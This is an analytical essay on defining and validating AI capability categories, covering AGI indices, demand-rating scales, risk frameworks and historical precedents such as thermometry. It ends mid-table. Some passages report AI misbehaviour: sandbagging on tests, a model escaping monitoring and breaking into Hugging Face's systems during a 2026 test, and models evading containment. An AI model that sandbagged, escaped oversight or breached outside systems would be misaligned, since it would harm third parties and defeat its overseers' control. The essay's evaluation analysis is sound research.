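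*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) presents another index based on the same theory, which uses five domains and gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability. A system with perfect cognitive scores and no body would get 50% on that index, but could get 100% on the one from Hendrycks and colleagues, who leave out physical abilities because they want to measure the mind.

The number of questions on each subject can also set weights that nobody chose. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. In a plain average over questions, a gain of one percentage point in law offsets a loss of almost six points in chemistry.

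A plain average also lets any strength make up for any weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explores averages that allow less of this, of the form

((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/*p*)

where each *s* is a model's score on one component as a share of full marks. With *p* = 1 this is the plain average. Smaller values of *p* penalize low scores more heavily, and as *p* approaches 0, a single zero brings the whole score down to zero. The two models from the example would score as follows:

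| Value of *p* | GPT-5 | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 52% |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 49% |

The rival overtakes GPT-5 even though every component still has the same weight. Which average is better depends on whether a user can work around a missing ability. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still be badly impaired if it stored no new memories. They recommend publishing all ten scores, which avoids the problem but gives up the single ranking.

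*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of definitions of AGI, draws the line in about the right place. CHC theory anchors the list of domains in research that nobody did with AI in mind, but adapting the tests, weighting the domains and combining the scores all involve discretion. (The audit also holds that the definition's proponents cannot revise the theory, which is slightly too strong, since one of them, Kevin McGrew, has published several versions of it.)

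### Rating what each question requires

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) applies its categories to the questions first. Its system, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), rates how much of each ability a question demands. Of its 18 scales, eleven cover cognitive abilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover kinds of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need for it, which make it harder without requiring a higher level of those abilities. A separate rating records how hard it is to guess the answer.

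Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more", and every level has a written description and three example questions. In one well-known puzzle, someone moves Sally's marble while she is away, and the question is where she will look for it. The puzzle might demand level 4 in understanding other minds and level 0 in reasoning about quantities.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, which produced 289,944 ratings. Five people also rated a sample and agreed on consensus ratings. The rank correlation between these and GPT-4o's ratings averaged 0.86 across the scales, so the levels seem clear enough for people and a model to apply them similarly.

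To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues select the questions on which no other demand has a higher level, and plot the model's success rate at each level of that scale. They fit an S-shaped curve to these rates and take the model's ability to be the level at which it succeeds half the time. For Llama 3.1 405B and knowledge of natural science, that level was 4.3, and the model got 62% of the selected questions right. If an evaluator repeated all the level 5 questions 500 times, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its success rate at each level would not change, so its measured ability would still be 4.3.

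An ability estimated this way depends only on the model's own results, whereas Epoch AI's scores can change when other models take the same tests. The ADeLe Team gives this as one of its main arguments for fixing abilities in advance, along with a criticism of factor analysis.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the ratings help predict which questions a model will get right. For each of 15 language models, they trained a random forest on the ratings to estimate the model's chance of answering each question correctly. They scored these predictions by AUROC, the probability that a question the model got right received a higher estimate than one it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5, and so does using the model's average accuracy as the estimate for every question.

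The average AUROC was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for tasks left out of the training data, and 0.75 for whole benchmarks left out. A language model fine-tuned to make the same predictions from the question text also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks, but it scored 0.79 on new tasks and much lower on new benchmarks. The ratings therefore seem to capture something about difficulty that carries over from one test to another.

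This is better evidence for the ratings than for 18 separate abilities. The random forest learns any pattern that connects ratings to success, and doesn't have to compare an ability with a demand. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of the scales predicted almost as well as the full set. Predictions for reasoning models lost the most accuracy on new benchmarks, which the team attributes partly to a shortage of very difficult questions.

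The units are less well justified than the categories. Zhou and colleagues describe the abilities as being on a ratio scale, where level 4 would be twice level 2, but people can agree on the order of the levels even if the steps between them are unequal. They also fit the curves with an artificial point at level 20, which has a success rate of zero and carries half the total weight. If a model still answers many level 5 questions correctly, its estimated ability depends partly on this artificial point.

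### How far the lists agree

Google DeepMind published its own list in March 2026, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The list has eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. It also has two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. The paper proposes giving the same private tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, then reporting the share of people each system outperforms on each faculty.

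They don't add the ten results together, so they don't need to weight the faculties against each other, although they still have to combine several tests within each one. Their published profiles are of hypothetical systems because good tests are missing for much of the list, especially metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public contest to help build the missing tests.

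The three lists overlap a good deal, but they disagree about some basic abilities:

| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | One of ten components | Measured separately | No scale |
| Storing new memories | One of ten components | Part of learning and memory | No scale |
| Metacognition | No component | One of ten faculties | Three scales |
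| Understanding other minds | Part of reasoning | Part of social cognition | One scale |

These differences affect the results. Zhou and colleagues think that working memory and processing speed, which matter a great deal in people, are not very informative about AI systems. If Hendrycks and colleagues dropped those two components and weighted the other eight equally, GPT-5 would score 62.5% instead of 57%.

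The ADeLe Team argues that the initial list matters little as long as researchers use it to build predictive models and can then select the dimensions that improve prediction. The team contrasts this approach with the OECD's scales, for which experts judge the level of each AI system. I find the argument convincing for prediction, where useless categories do little harm and others can often make up for a missing one. It doesn't apply to an index with equal weights, because every category affects the total whether or not it predicts anything.

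### Human tests and artificial minds

Sühr and colleagues object to giving language models psychological tests, because psychologists design and check each test for a particular population, usually people of a certain age and language. They compare it to attaching a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse.

Before comparing two groups, psychologists check for measurement invariance. A test has this property if test-takers with the same level of a trait have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. In people, being able to repeat nine digits backwards indicates a good working memory, which also helps them follow a complicated argument. A language model still has the digits in its input when it answers, so a perfect score may be very weak evidence of how well it follows arguments.

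Sühr and colleagues give an example from personality tests, where some statements are reversed so that agreeing with them lowers the score. If a model always chooses 4 out of 5, its reversed answers count as 2. With equal numbers of each kind, its average is 3, which is close to the human average even though the model gave every statement the same answer.

Burnell and colleagues partly avoid this objection because they ask what a system can accomplish and leave open how it does so. An evaluator can report that a model forgets a user's instructions by the next day without assuming that it has a human kind of memory. But to infer from a planning test that a model can manage a long project, she needs evidence that scores on the test predict success at such projects in AI systems. Burnell and colleagues accept that researchers still have to establish these connections.

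The two views can lead to different scores for the same system. Suppose a model saves notes to a file and consults them a week later. Hendrycks and colleagues regard outside search and very long inputs as ways to compensate for missing memory, so they would probably give the notes little credit. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and might count the notes as memory. The second approach seems better for predicting whether the system can do a week's work, but a developer can learn more from the first about what the underlying model lacks.

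### Lists of dangerous abilities

Companies that list dangerous abilities separate them by the harm they could do and the precautions they require, even if models' scores on them rise together. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which abilities the company tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a certain level. By severe harm, OpenAI means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It tracks an ability if the risk meets five criteria:

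1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: it can find or build tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: there is a plausible scenario in which the harm reaches the level defined above.
4. Net new: people could not already cause the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm immediately, or could not feasibly prevent it once the event had occurred.

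Three categories qualified: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI placed five others on a second list for further research, including sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests). The revision also changed the status of several abilities that the company had tracked before:

| Ability | Change in April 2025 | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Separated from "model autonomy" and still tracked | The criteria: OpenAI called the risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable |
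| Long-range autonomy and self-replication | Moved to the research list | A judgement that the accounts of possible harm were not yet mature |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Moved to the research list | Mainly measurability: OpenAI cannot fully study the risk without classified information |
| Persuasion | Removed from the framework | A judgement: OpenAI said it did not fit the criteria but did not say which one it failed |

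OpenAI introduced the five criteria in the same revision as these changes. It may have written the criteria first and then applied them, or written them to fit decisions it had already made. Outsiders will learn more about how far the criteria bind the company when it applies them to an ability it had not considered when writing them.

OpenAI said it removed persuasion because it limits the framework to severe harms and because many of the problems need society-wide solutions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that persuasion was no longer even on the research list. He cited the highest threshold in the first version, a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Such a model could surely cause severe harm. To exclude persuasion under the criteria, OpenAI would have to argue that models are unlikely to become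 so persuasive or that the damage would be slow and reversible, and the need for a response from society doesn't establish either.

Google DeepMind made the opposite choice in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The category covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The company chooses categories by looking for foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm. It had no checklist like OpenAI's, so adding the category was also a judgement.

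The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI combines a fixed list of risks with an open one. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For their most advanced models, signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also follow a set procedure to look for other risks to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and judge whether each one is systemic, considering features such as how quickly the harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it.

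In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that explains how the company's practices meet the code and a Californian law. It has risk tiers for harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control and the four kinds of weapons. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The company had removed persuasion from that framework's list a year earlier. It seems to have included manipulation in the new document because of the legal requirement, since the five criteria had excluded it.

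Writing thresholds in advance can still be useful. In 2025, OpenAI defined a "Critical" level of cyber ability, which a model would reach if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's model Astra might meet this threshold, and OpenAI confirmed in September that it did. OpenAI wrote the definition before the model existed, so it could not have fitted the definition to the results. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

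OpenAI also said in August that it was rewriting the framework. This did not break its own rules, because it had said in 2025 that it expected to update the text before any model became Critical. But if a company can revise its list just as a threshold begins to restrict it, outsiders have less reason to rely on the list.

### What a fixed list keeps constant

An evaluator who keeps the same ten components for a decade can, in principle, compare the earliest models with the latest, even if no single test lasts that long. But the tests within each component will change. Since Hendrycks and colleagues let graders use the best tests available, a model could lose points in visual reasoning because somebody has written a harder test. Two graders could also give the same model different totals.

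ADeLe's written levels are more stable, but a rater still has to apply them. If a newer model rated many questions 3 where GPT-4o rated them 4, the estimated abilities would fall even though the tested systems hadn't changed. An evaluator could prevent this by keeping the old rater or by re-rating all the old questions with the new one.

The lists also depend partly on which models are being tested. Adding another model to the comparison doesn't change a model's ADeLe profile, but Zhou and colleagues left out auditory processing because it didn't apply to their language models. The set of questions matters too. Only about 300 of their questions were useful for measuring the understanding of other minds, so they advise caution about those estimates.

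### Abilities that no list foresaw

Burnell and colleagues are certain that AI systems will develop abilities that don't fit their list. They note that some systems already perceive their surroundings with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. People don't have this sense, so an evaluator can't report what share of people a system outperforms. Comparing the system with people who use lidar equipment would partly measure the equipment.

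Adding a category can disrupt comparisons with earlier results. If Hendrycks and colleagues added an eleventh, equally weighted component and GPT-5 scored zero on it, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to 52%. They would have to recalculate every earlier score to keep the trend consistent.

Adding a new ability is easier with ADeLe, because researchers could write a nineteenth scale, rate the existing questions on it, and estimate the ability from answers they have already collected. The other 18 estimates might shift slightly, because Zhou and colleagues measure each ability using only questions on which no other demand is higher. If none of the existing questions require the new ability, researchers need new questions and have to test the old models again, if those models are still available.

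Risk lists have procedures for adding new categories. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version, included work on finding new categories of risk, which the company called "unknown unknowns". The current research list and the open part of the EU code have a similar purpose. These procedures allow a new ability to be added once somebody notices it, but they don't ensure that anybody will, and they don't specify what evidence should be enough to add it.

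A danger can also come from a combination of abilities already on the list. In 2025, OpenAI warned that a model with strong cyber skills and long-range autonomy might get around the restricted environments and monitoring meant to contain it. OpenAI tracked cyber skills, but long-range autonomy was only on its research list. In July 2026, during a test, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted the model that escaped was never monitored. OpenAI had already named both abilities and the danger of combining them, so in this case better precautions would have helped more than another category.

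## Positing units and categories from evidence

A procedure for adding abilities to a list still needs a rule about evidence. Suppose an evaluator notices that a new model can do something unfamiliar. If she waits for conclusive evidence before naming the ability, other models may acquire it before anyone tests for it. If she names everything that surprises her, she will soon have hundreds of unusable categories. A posit is a compromise in which she chooses a name for the ability now and records in advance which results would make her revise or drop it.

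A category should also be useful beyond the problem that prompted it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), a paper about what AI systems tend to do, warns that building categories separately for each problem produces profiles that nobody can compare.

### Starting from axioms or from data

Perrier contrasts two ways of arriving at a category. In the axiomatic approach, an evaluator names an attribute and states what must be true of it. For example, if A is at least as persuasive as B, and B is at least as persuasive as C, then A must be at least as persuasive as C. If the results violate this, she knows exactly which assumption failed. But she has to think of the attribute first. In the statistical approach, she collects results from many tests and looks for patterns with methods such as factor analysis, so she may find a category that nobody had named. Perrier thinks researchers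 might discover in this way that language models can reason about other minds. He considers axioms alone too rigid for systems this complex, and wants to combine the two approaches.

He also proposes the mathematical condition that an "AI observable" must be a measurable function from a system's possible states to numbers. Roughly, if the available evidence can't distinguish two states, the function must give both the same number. An evaluator who sees only a model's answers can't give different deception scores to two models that answer identically, although one who can inspect the networks might. The condition excludes categories that nobody has connected to a procedure, but it allows arbitrary ones, such as the number of times the letter "e" appears in a model's answers.

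### An ability that only one model has

Factor analysis identifies abilities from differences between models. The ADeLe Team points out that it will therefore miss an ability that most models of a generation share or that most of them lack.

Suppose ten models take a hacking test, which each of them passes or fails. If *p* is the share that pass, the variance of the results is *p*(1 − *p*):

| Models that pass | Variance |
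|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0 |

A factor for hacking could appear as the ability spreads and disappear once every model has it, even though no model has lost it.

If only one model passes, all the variance in hacking scores comes from that model. Suppose the ten models have general scores of 1 to 10, one each. If the model at 10 passes, hacking correlates with general ability at 0.52. If the model at 5 passes instead, the correlation is −0.06. The apparent relationship between the two abilities depends entirely on which developer's model passes first.

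A second hacking test wouldn't solve the problem. If the same model is the only one to pass both tests, they correlate perfectly and form a factor. But any two tests that only this model passes, such as a hacking test and a test of reading lidar data, would also correlate perfectly and form a factor. The factor would distinguish that model from the others without showing what it can do.

The ADeLe Team also thinks it is inconsistent to say that language models have only one to three underlying capabilities and that their abilities are jagged, meaning much stronger on some tasks than on others. The two claims may be compatible, because in factor analysis each test also has its own unexplained part, which leaves room for jaggedness. But a new ability may be hidden in that part, so this doesn't help an evaluator looking for one.

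### Agreement between different tests

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several attributes by several methods. Tests of one attribute should agree even if their methods differ, which is convergent validity. They should also agree with one another more than with tests of other attributes, which is discriminant validity. Suppose an evaluator tests many models on hacking and coding, using written questions and practical tasks for each. Here are two invented sets of correlations:

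| Pair of tests | Grouped by ability | Grouped by format |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking questions, hacking tasks | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Coding questions, coding tasks | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Hacking questions, coding questions | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Hacking tasks, coding tasks | 0.5 | 0.8 |

If the tests group by ability, the evaluator has some reason to treat hacking as a separate category. If they group by format, a high score on the hacking questions may mostly reflect skill at answering written questions.

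In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted this method to 56 existing benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, with four capability concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven safety concepts, such as bias. Capability benchmarks often correlated as strongly with benchmarks for other concepts as with those for their own. Safety benchmarks often correlated weakly even with others for the same concept. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format correlated more strongly than benchmarks for the same concept.

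A benchmark may measure something other than what its name suggests. BBQ is a set of questions about social bias, but its accuracy score ranked models more like reasoning tests did than like other bias tests did. This matters because developers often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for new commercial models.

The ADeLe Team found a similar problem by examining what the questions require. For each of 14 benchmarks, it compared the abilities the benchmark was claimed to measure with those it did measure. The two sets shared at most 40% of their combined abilities, and for nine benchmarks they shared none.

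Desai and colleagues also used a check that would work for testing a proposed new category. For each pair of benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers, they hid a fifth of the results and predicted them in two ways, first with one ability per model and then with a separate ability for each benchmark. If separate abilities don't improve the predictions, the pair gives no reason to posit two abilities.

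Failing to separate two concepts is weaker evidence that they are the same when the models tested vary greatly in size. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and differences that large can make even unrelated tests correlate. Models of similar size would provide a fairer test of whether reasoning and knowledge are distinct. Desai and colleagues note that a weak correlation between two reasoning benchmarks is also ambiguous, because one benchmark may be invalid or their authors may mean different things by reasoning.

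### A place among other abilities

In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that an abstract attribute gets its meaning from a nomological network, a web of lawful relations to other attributes and to things people can observe. Freiesleben (2026) applies this idea to language models in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. The evaluator first writes down how an ability should relate to narrow tasks and to other abilities. She then writes a benchmark for each task, combines the results into a score for the ability, and checks whether the scores of many models show the expected relations.

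She might expect hacking scores to rise with coding scores, to improve more after training on security problems than on poetry, and to fall when the model loses access to its tools. If training on poetry helped just as much, she would have to reconsider what her test measures.

But an unexpected result doesn't show what went wrong. Freiesleben considers a model that scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities would not predict. Either one of the benchmarks is poor or the relation between the two abilities doesn't hold in language models. He would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because machine-learning researchers have little experience of validating them. That argument is less convincing when the expected relations come from human psychology, because working memory tests may not measure the same thing in language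 models as in people.

The expected relations should also be realistic. In a worked example, Freiesleben expects no correlation between reasoning and emotional intelligence. Because large models tend to do better on almost everything, very few pairs of abilities would meet that standard. Campbell and Fiske set a more useful requirement, that the correlation be lower than the one between two tests of the same ability.

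A network of relations can fit the evidence even when the score measures something other than intended. For example, a score meant to measure hacking ability might instead measure persistence on long tasks, and it would still rise with coding scores and fall when the model has no tools. To rule this out, the evaluator needs at least one relation on which the two explanations differ, such as how well the model does on short hacking problems.

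### Better predictions

A forecaster will want to know whether a new category predicts anything that existing scores do not. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) tested this for propensities, which are tendencies to act in a certain way, and found that propensities and capabilities together predicted performance better than capabilities alone. A model might be able to assess loan applications but do the job badly because it is too cautious or too bold. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* therefore treats success as most likely when a propensity lies within some interval, whereas more of a capability should never make success less likely.

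A new score can improve predictions without measuring anything new. Suppose coding ability alone determines how well models do at some job, and half of the variance in a coding test's scores is noise. The test will explain 50% of the variance in job performance. Adding a second test of the same ability, with equally large but independent errors, will raise this to 67%, because averaging the two scores reduces the noise. An evaluator who had labelled the second test "hacking" might think she had found a second ability. She should therefore compare the improvement from adding a hacking test with the improvement from adding another coding test.

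An evaluator should also test the category's predictions on benchmarks and models that she did not use to build it. Kearns did this for benchmarks. The capabilities he estimated after accounting for model size and measurement error predicted new benchmarks more accurately than the components used in Ruan and colleagues' observational scaling laws. Zhu's study showed that the results of this kind of test can conflict with a count of factors, so the evaluator should say beforehand how much weight she will give each.

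### The same meaning for every model

A new category also needs measurement invariance, so that its scores mean the same thing for every model. Suppose one model attempts every hacking problem and solves 54% of them. Another refuses 40% of the problems and solves 90% of the rest, so it also scores 54%. But the second model would be much more dangerous if somebody found a way around its refusals.

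To check for this, an evaluator can look for groups of models that have the same overall score but do well on different questions. If one developer's models fail only where the instructions use an unfamiliar format, for example, she can rewrite the instructions and test again. If a difference remains, Perrier suggests she may need additional categories, including some that apply only to larger systems. She should not add them too quickly, because enough additional categories could explain away any inconsistent result. The check also needs several models from each group, so it may not work for a new ability that only one model has.

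### When an ability shows itself

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, offer a way to study a single model. They define a capability as a disposition, a stable property that determines what a system would do under various conditions. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if it hit the floor hard enough. They write the chance of a behaviour *v* as

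*p*(*v* | π, θ)

where π stands for the conditions and θ for the relevant properties of the system. A capability describes how this chance changes with the demands of a task, and a propensity describes how it changes with incentives.

On this account, an average score leaves out most of what an evaluator needs to know. For example, a test might divide its sums equally among the four combinations of short or long numbers and few or many steps. If one model solves all and only the sums with short numbers, and another solves all and only the sums with few steps, both score 50%, but only the first would be useful for calculations with short numbers and many steps.

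Voudouris and colleagues say that an evaluator measuring a disposition has to specify which system she is testing, since a model with a safety filter is a different system from the same model without one. She then proposes which conditions matter, measures them without looking at the model's results, and varies them to see how its success changes. Measuring the conditions independently prevents circularity, because if "difficult" only means that models tend to fail, difficulty can't explain why they fail. Voudouris and colleagues make this objection to item response models that estimate ability and difficulty from scores alone, though they accept such models when a theory of the tasks supports them.

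Unlike factor analysis, this method doesn't need other models for comparison, because the variation comes from the tasks. It might also help with abilities that nobody can safely test in full. Engineers estimate the strength of a material from tests that don't destroy it, and an evaluator could similarly extrapolate from harmless tasks to dangerous ones. But she would need to know that both kinds of task become difficult for the same reasons, and the success rate could still change abruptly just beyond the range she tested.

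The choice of conditions is itself a posit, and Voudouris and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows which features of mathematical or security problems make them hard for language models. The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick's rules of thumb, reproduced in *Extended Intelligence* (2022), can at least exclude very vague categories. A disposition has a characteristic result and circumstances that trigger that result. For example, a fragile glass breaks when struck. "Solves unfamiliar security problems without help" can meet this standard, but "is generally dangerous" is too vague until somebody says what the system would do and when.

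A model has many dispositions, and only some are worth naming. *Capabilities* (Beverley, Limbaugh and colleagues, 2024) defines capabilities as the dispositions that people have an interest in seeing realized. If this definition is right, evidence can show that a model has a disposition, but whether it counts as a capability also depends on what people care about.

### Emotional intelligence as a precedent

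Psychologists have argued over new categories before, including emotional intelligence, which Peter Salovey and John Mayer proposed in 1990 as the ability to recognize emotions, reason about them and use them to guide thought and action. Daniel Goleman's 1995 bestseller made the term famous and broadened it to include traits such as persistence. Researchers soon measured it both with ability tests, which set problems such as identifying the emotion in a face, and with questionnaires, which asked people to describe themselves.

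Across studies, scores on the two kinds of test usually correlate at only about 0.1 to 0.3, although both are meant to measure emotional intelligence. Many of the questionnaires also overlap heavily with established personality traits. Critics such as Edwin Locke argued that the concept had become too broad to mean anything, and that the defensible part of it was just ordinary intelligence applied to emotions.

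The ability tests separate emotional intelligence from other abilities more clearly. In 2014 Carolyn MacCann and colleagues gave nearly 700 students an emotional intelligence test along with tests of established abilities such as reasoning and knowledge. The emotional intelligence scores formed their own group, which was related to general intelligence much as the other broad abilities were. This is good evidence for a distinct ability, though one study can't show how well the result holds outside American colleges.

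Predicting job performance has proved harder. Dana Joseph and Daniel Newman pooled earlier studies in 2010 and found that ability tests of emotional intelligence added almost nothing to intelligence and personality tests as predictors of job performance in general. They were more useful for jobs that require people to manage emotions, such as dealing with customers. The broad questionnaires improved predictions more, but in 2015 Joseph, Newman and others found that this improvement disappeared once they accounted for several other traits that psychologists could already measure, including people's confidence in their own abilities.

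The right answers are also hard to determine. The best-known ability test gives credit for agreeing with the majority of a large sample or with a panel of experts. Someone who understood emotions better than either group might lose points for it. A benchmark has the same weakness if people grade an AI system on something it does better than they do.

The evidence has improved the category but has not settled every argument about it. Most researchers now treat the ability and the self-described trait as different things, and many have dropped one of the four original parts of the ability because its test results were not distinct from those of the other parts. AI evaluators could expect a new category to change in similar ways, but they have far fewer subjects. A psychologist can recruit hundreds of people who developed more or less independently, whereas many AI models are versions of one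 another.

### How temperature got its unit

A category can pass all of these tests even if its scores show only order and have no meaningful unit. Temperature is the usual example of a quantity that progressed from order to a meaningful unit. The philosopher Hasok Chang tells its history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

Early thermometer makers needed fixed points, but boiling water was an unreliable one because its temperature varied with the vessel and the air dissolved in the water. In 1777 a committee of the Royal Society recommended using the steam above the water, which was steadier. Thermometers that agreed at both fixed points still disagreed between them. If mercury, alcohol and water thermometers all read 0 in melting ice and 100 in steam, the alcohol one will read about 44 and the water one about 26 when the mercury one reads 50.

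To find out which liquid expanded evenly, an experimenter seemed to need a thermometer that was already correct. In the eighteenth century, Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid this circularity by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water and taking the mixture's temperature to be exactly 50 degrees. The mercury thermometer gave the closest reading. But his method assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree, which he could not check without a thermometer already known to be correct.

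Henri Victor Regnault made fewer assumptions in the 1840s. He reasoned that two thermometers of the same type should at least agree with each other if that type is any good. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, but air thermometers agreed closely even when he changed the density of the air. This gave him a reason to prefer air, though it did not prove that air expands evenly.

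William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then found a definition of temperature that did not depend on any particular substance. If an ideal engine takes 400 units of heat from a hot body and releases 300 to a cold one, the hot body's absolute temperature is four thirds of the cold one's, whatever the engine contains. Nobody can build an ideal engine, so Thomson and James Joule measured how far real gases depart from ideal behaviour and used the results to correct air thermometers. Chang calls this kind of process epistemic iteration. Researchers start with an imperfect standard, use it to develop better theories, and then correct the standard with those theories.

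Thermodynamics still allowed more than one absolute temperature scale. The one Thomson proposed in 1848 was in effect the logarithm of the later one. Both were independent of the substance in the thermometer, but physicists preferred the later scale because it made their laws simpler. Similarly, a good theory of AI capability might not settle whether to report time horizons in hours or in doublings.

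Voudouris and colleagues compare today's benchmarks to an earlier stage of this history. Imagine testing a cup of tea with several marked tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. If five out of eight indicators respond, the tea has a temperature of "62.5%". The number does tend to rise with the heat of the tea, but it depends on which indicators happened to be available. (They also say that early thermometry relied on phlogiston. The discarded theory of heat was caloric, whereas phlogiston was supposed to explain burning.)

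AI evaluators could apply Regnault's test by calculating a capability index twice, from two random halves of its benchmarks, and checking whether the gaps between models agree. If one half puts two models 10 points apart and the other puts them 20 apart, the points don't yet have a stable meaning. Agreement would be less informative if both halves used the same assumed curve, just as two mercury thermometers made of the same glass can agree and both be wrong.

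The comparison with temperature has a more basic flaw. Heat flows from the hotter of two bodies to the colder, so bodies can be ordered by temperature without a thermometer, but no comparable process ranks a model that is better at maths against one that is better at coding. Thomson also had a law connecting temperature to heat and work. AI researchers have laws connecting training computation to average loss, but none that connects general capability to another quantity and holds whatever the test. They may eventually find one. General capability may also be a mixture, like fitness in athletes, with only some parts that will ever have natural units.

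### Whether a category has to be real

Realists and operationalists disagree about what a good score refers to. Freiesleben attributes a strong form of realism to Denny Borsboom, who holds that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in scores. If hacking ability is a real cause, an evaluator has some reason to expect it to affect a model's behaviour in situations she hasn't tested. The best objection is that nobody knows what it would take to find such a cause in a language model. Freiesleben notes that researchers have identified internal mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as adding numbers, but not convincingly for anything as broad as reasoning.

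An operationalist, following the physicist Percy Bridgman, would say that hacking ability is whatever a specified test measures. This forces people to be precise and avoids arguments about hidden causes, but it also makes criticizing a test impossible. Mercury and alcohol thermometers would measure two different quantities, so neither could be more accurate. If an evaluator corrected wrong answers in the answer key of her hacking test, she would be measuring a new quantity with the same name, not measuring hacking ability better.

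An intermediate view treats categories as tools that researchers revise as they learn. The history of temperature supports this view, since people improved thermometers for decades while believing a false theory of heat. The best objection is that a tool can help some people and harm others. A developer might find it convenient to treat hacking as ordinary coding, because a separate category would require extra precautions. The category is then too easy to revise, unless the developer has committed to tests whose results could go against its interests.

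Perrier calls his position methodological realism. He assumes that AI systems have stable hidden attributes and takes consistent, predictive measurements as evidence that they do. But predictive success is only weak evidence of a single cause, as the debate over the general factor showed.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, suggest a practical way to proceed while the philosophical question is open. They ask whether a particular conclusion follows from the benchmark results and stated assumptions. An evaluator lists those assumptions, looks for evidence for and against each, and narrows her conclusion to what the evidence supports. "This model solves most problems like the ones we set" needs few assumptions, while "this model can attack real networks" needs many more. The dispute between realists and their critics matters mainly for the second claim, because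 the evaluator is extrapolating to conditions she can't test and needs a reason to expect the same pattern there.

### A candidate: autonomous cyber-attack ability

Autonomous cyber-attack ability is a good candidate for a new category. Claude Mythos Preview was well above the trend on one set of cyber tasks but apparently close to it on a general index, and an unexpected gap like this might justify a new category. A company or regulator can track the ability simply because it could cause harm, but it is less clear whether the category describes anything beyond coding skill, security knowledge and persistence on long tasks.

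An evaluator would first state the conditions. "Autonomous" could mean that the system receives a goal and an isolated practice network, and no help after that. She would also have to specify its tools, its computing budget and whether its safety filters are on. Tests in which people carry out an attack with a model's help would be unsuitable because, as Voudouris and colleagues point out, the results depend heavily on the people's skill and motivation.

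To check whether different tests agree, she would need results for the same models from independently designed practice networks and from another format, such as isolated security problems. To separate the ability from others, she would need ordinary software tasks that take people equally long. Here are two ways the results might come out for a new model:

| Tasks | Earlier model | New model, general improvement | New model, specific improvement |
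|---|---|---|---|
| Short software | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| Long software | 20% | 60% | 25% |
| Short security | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Long security | 10% | 50% | 50% |

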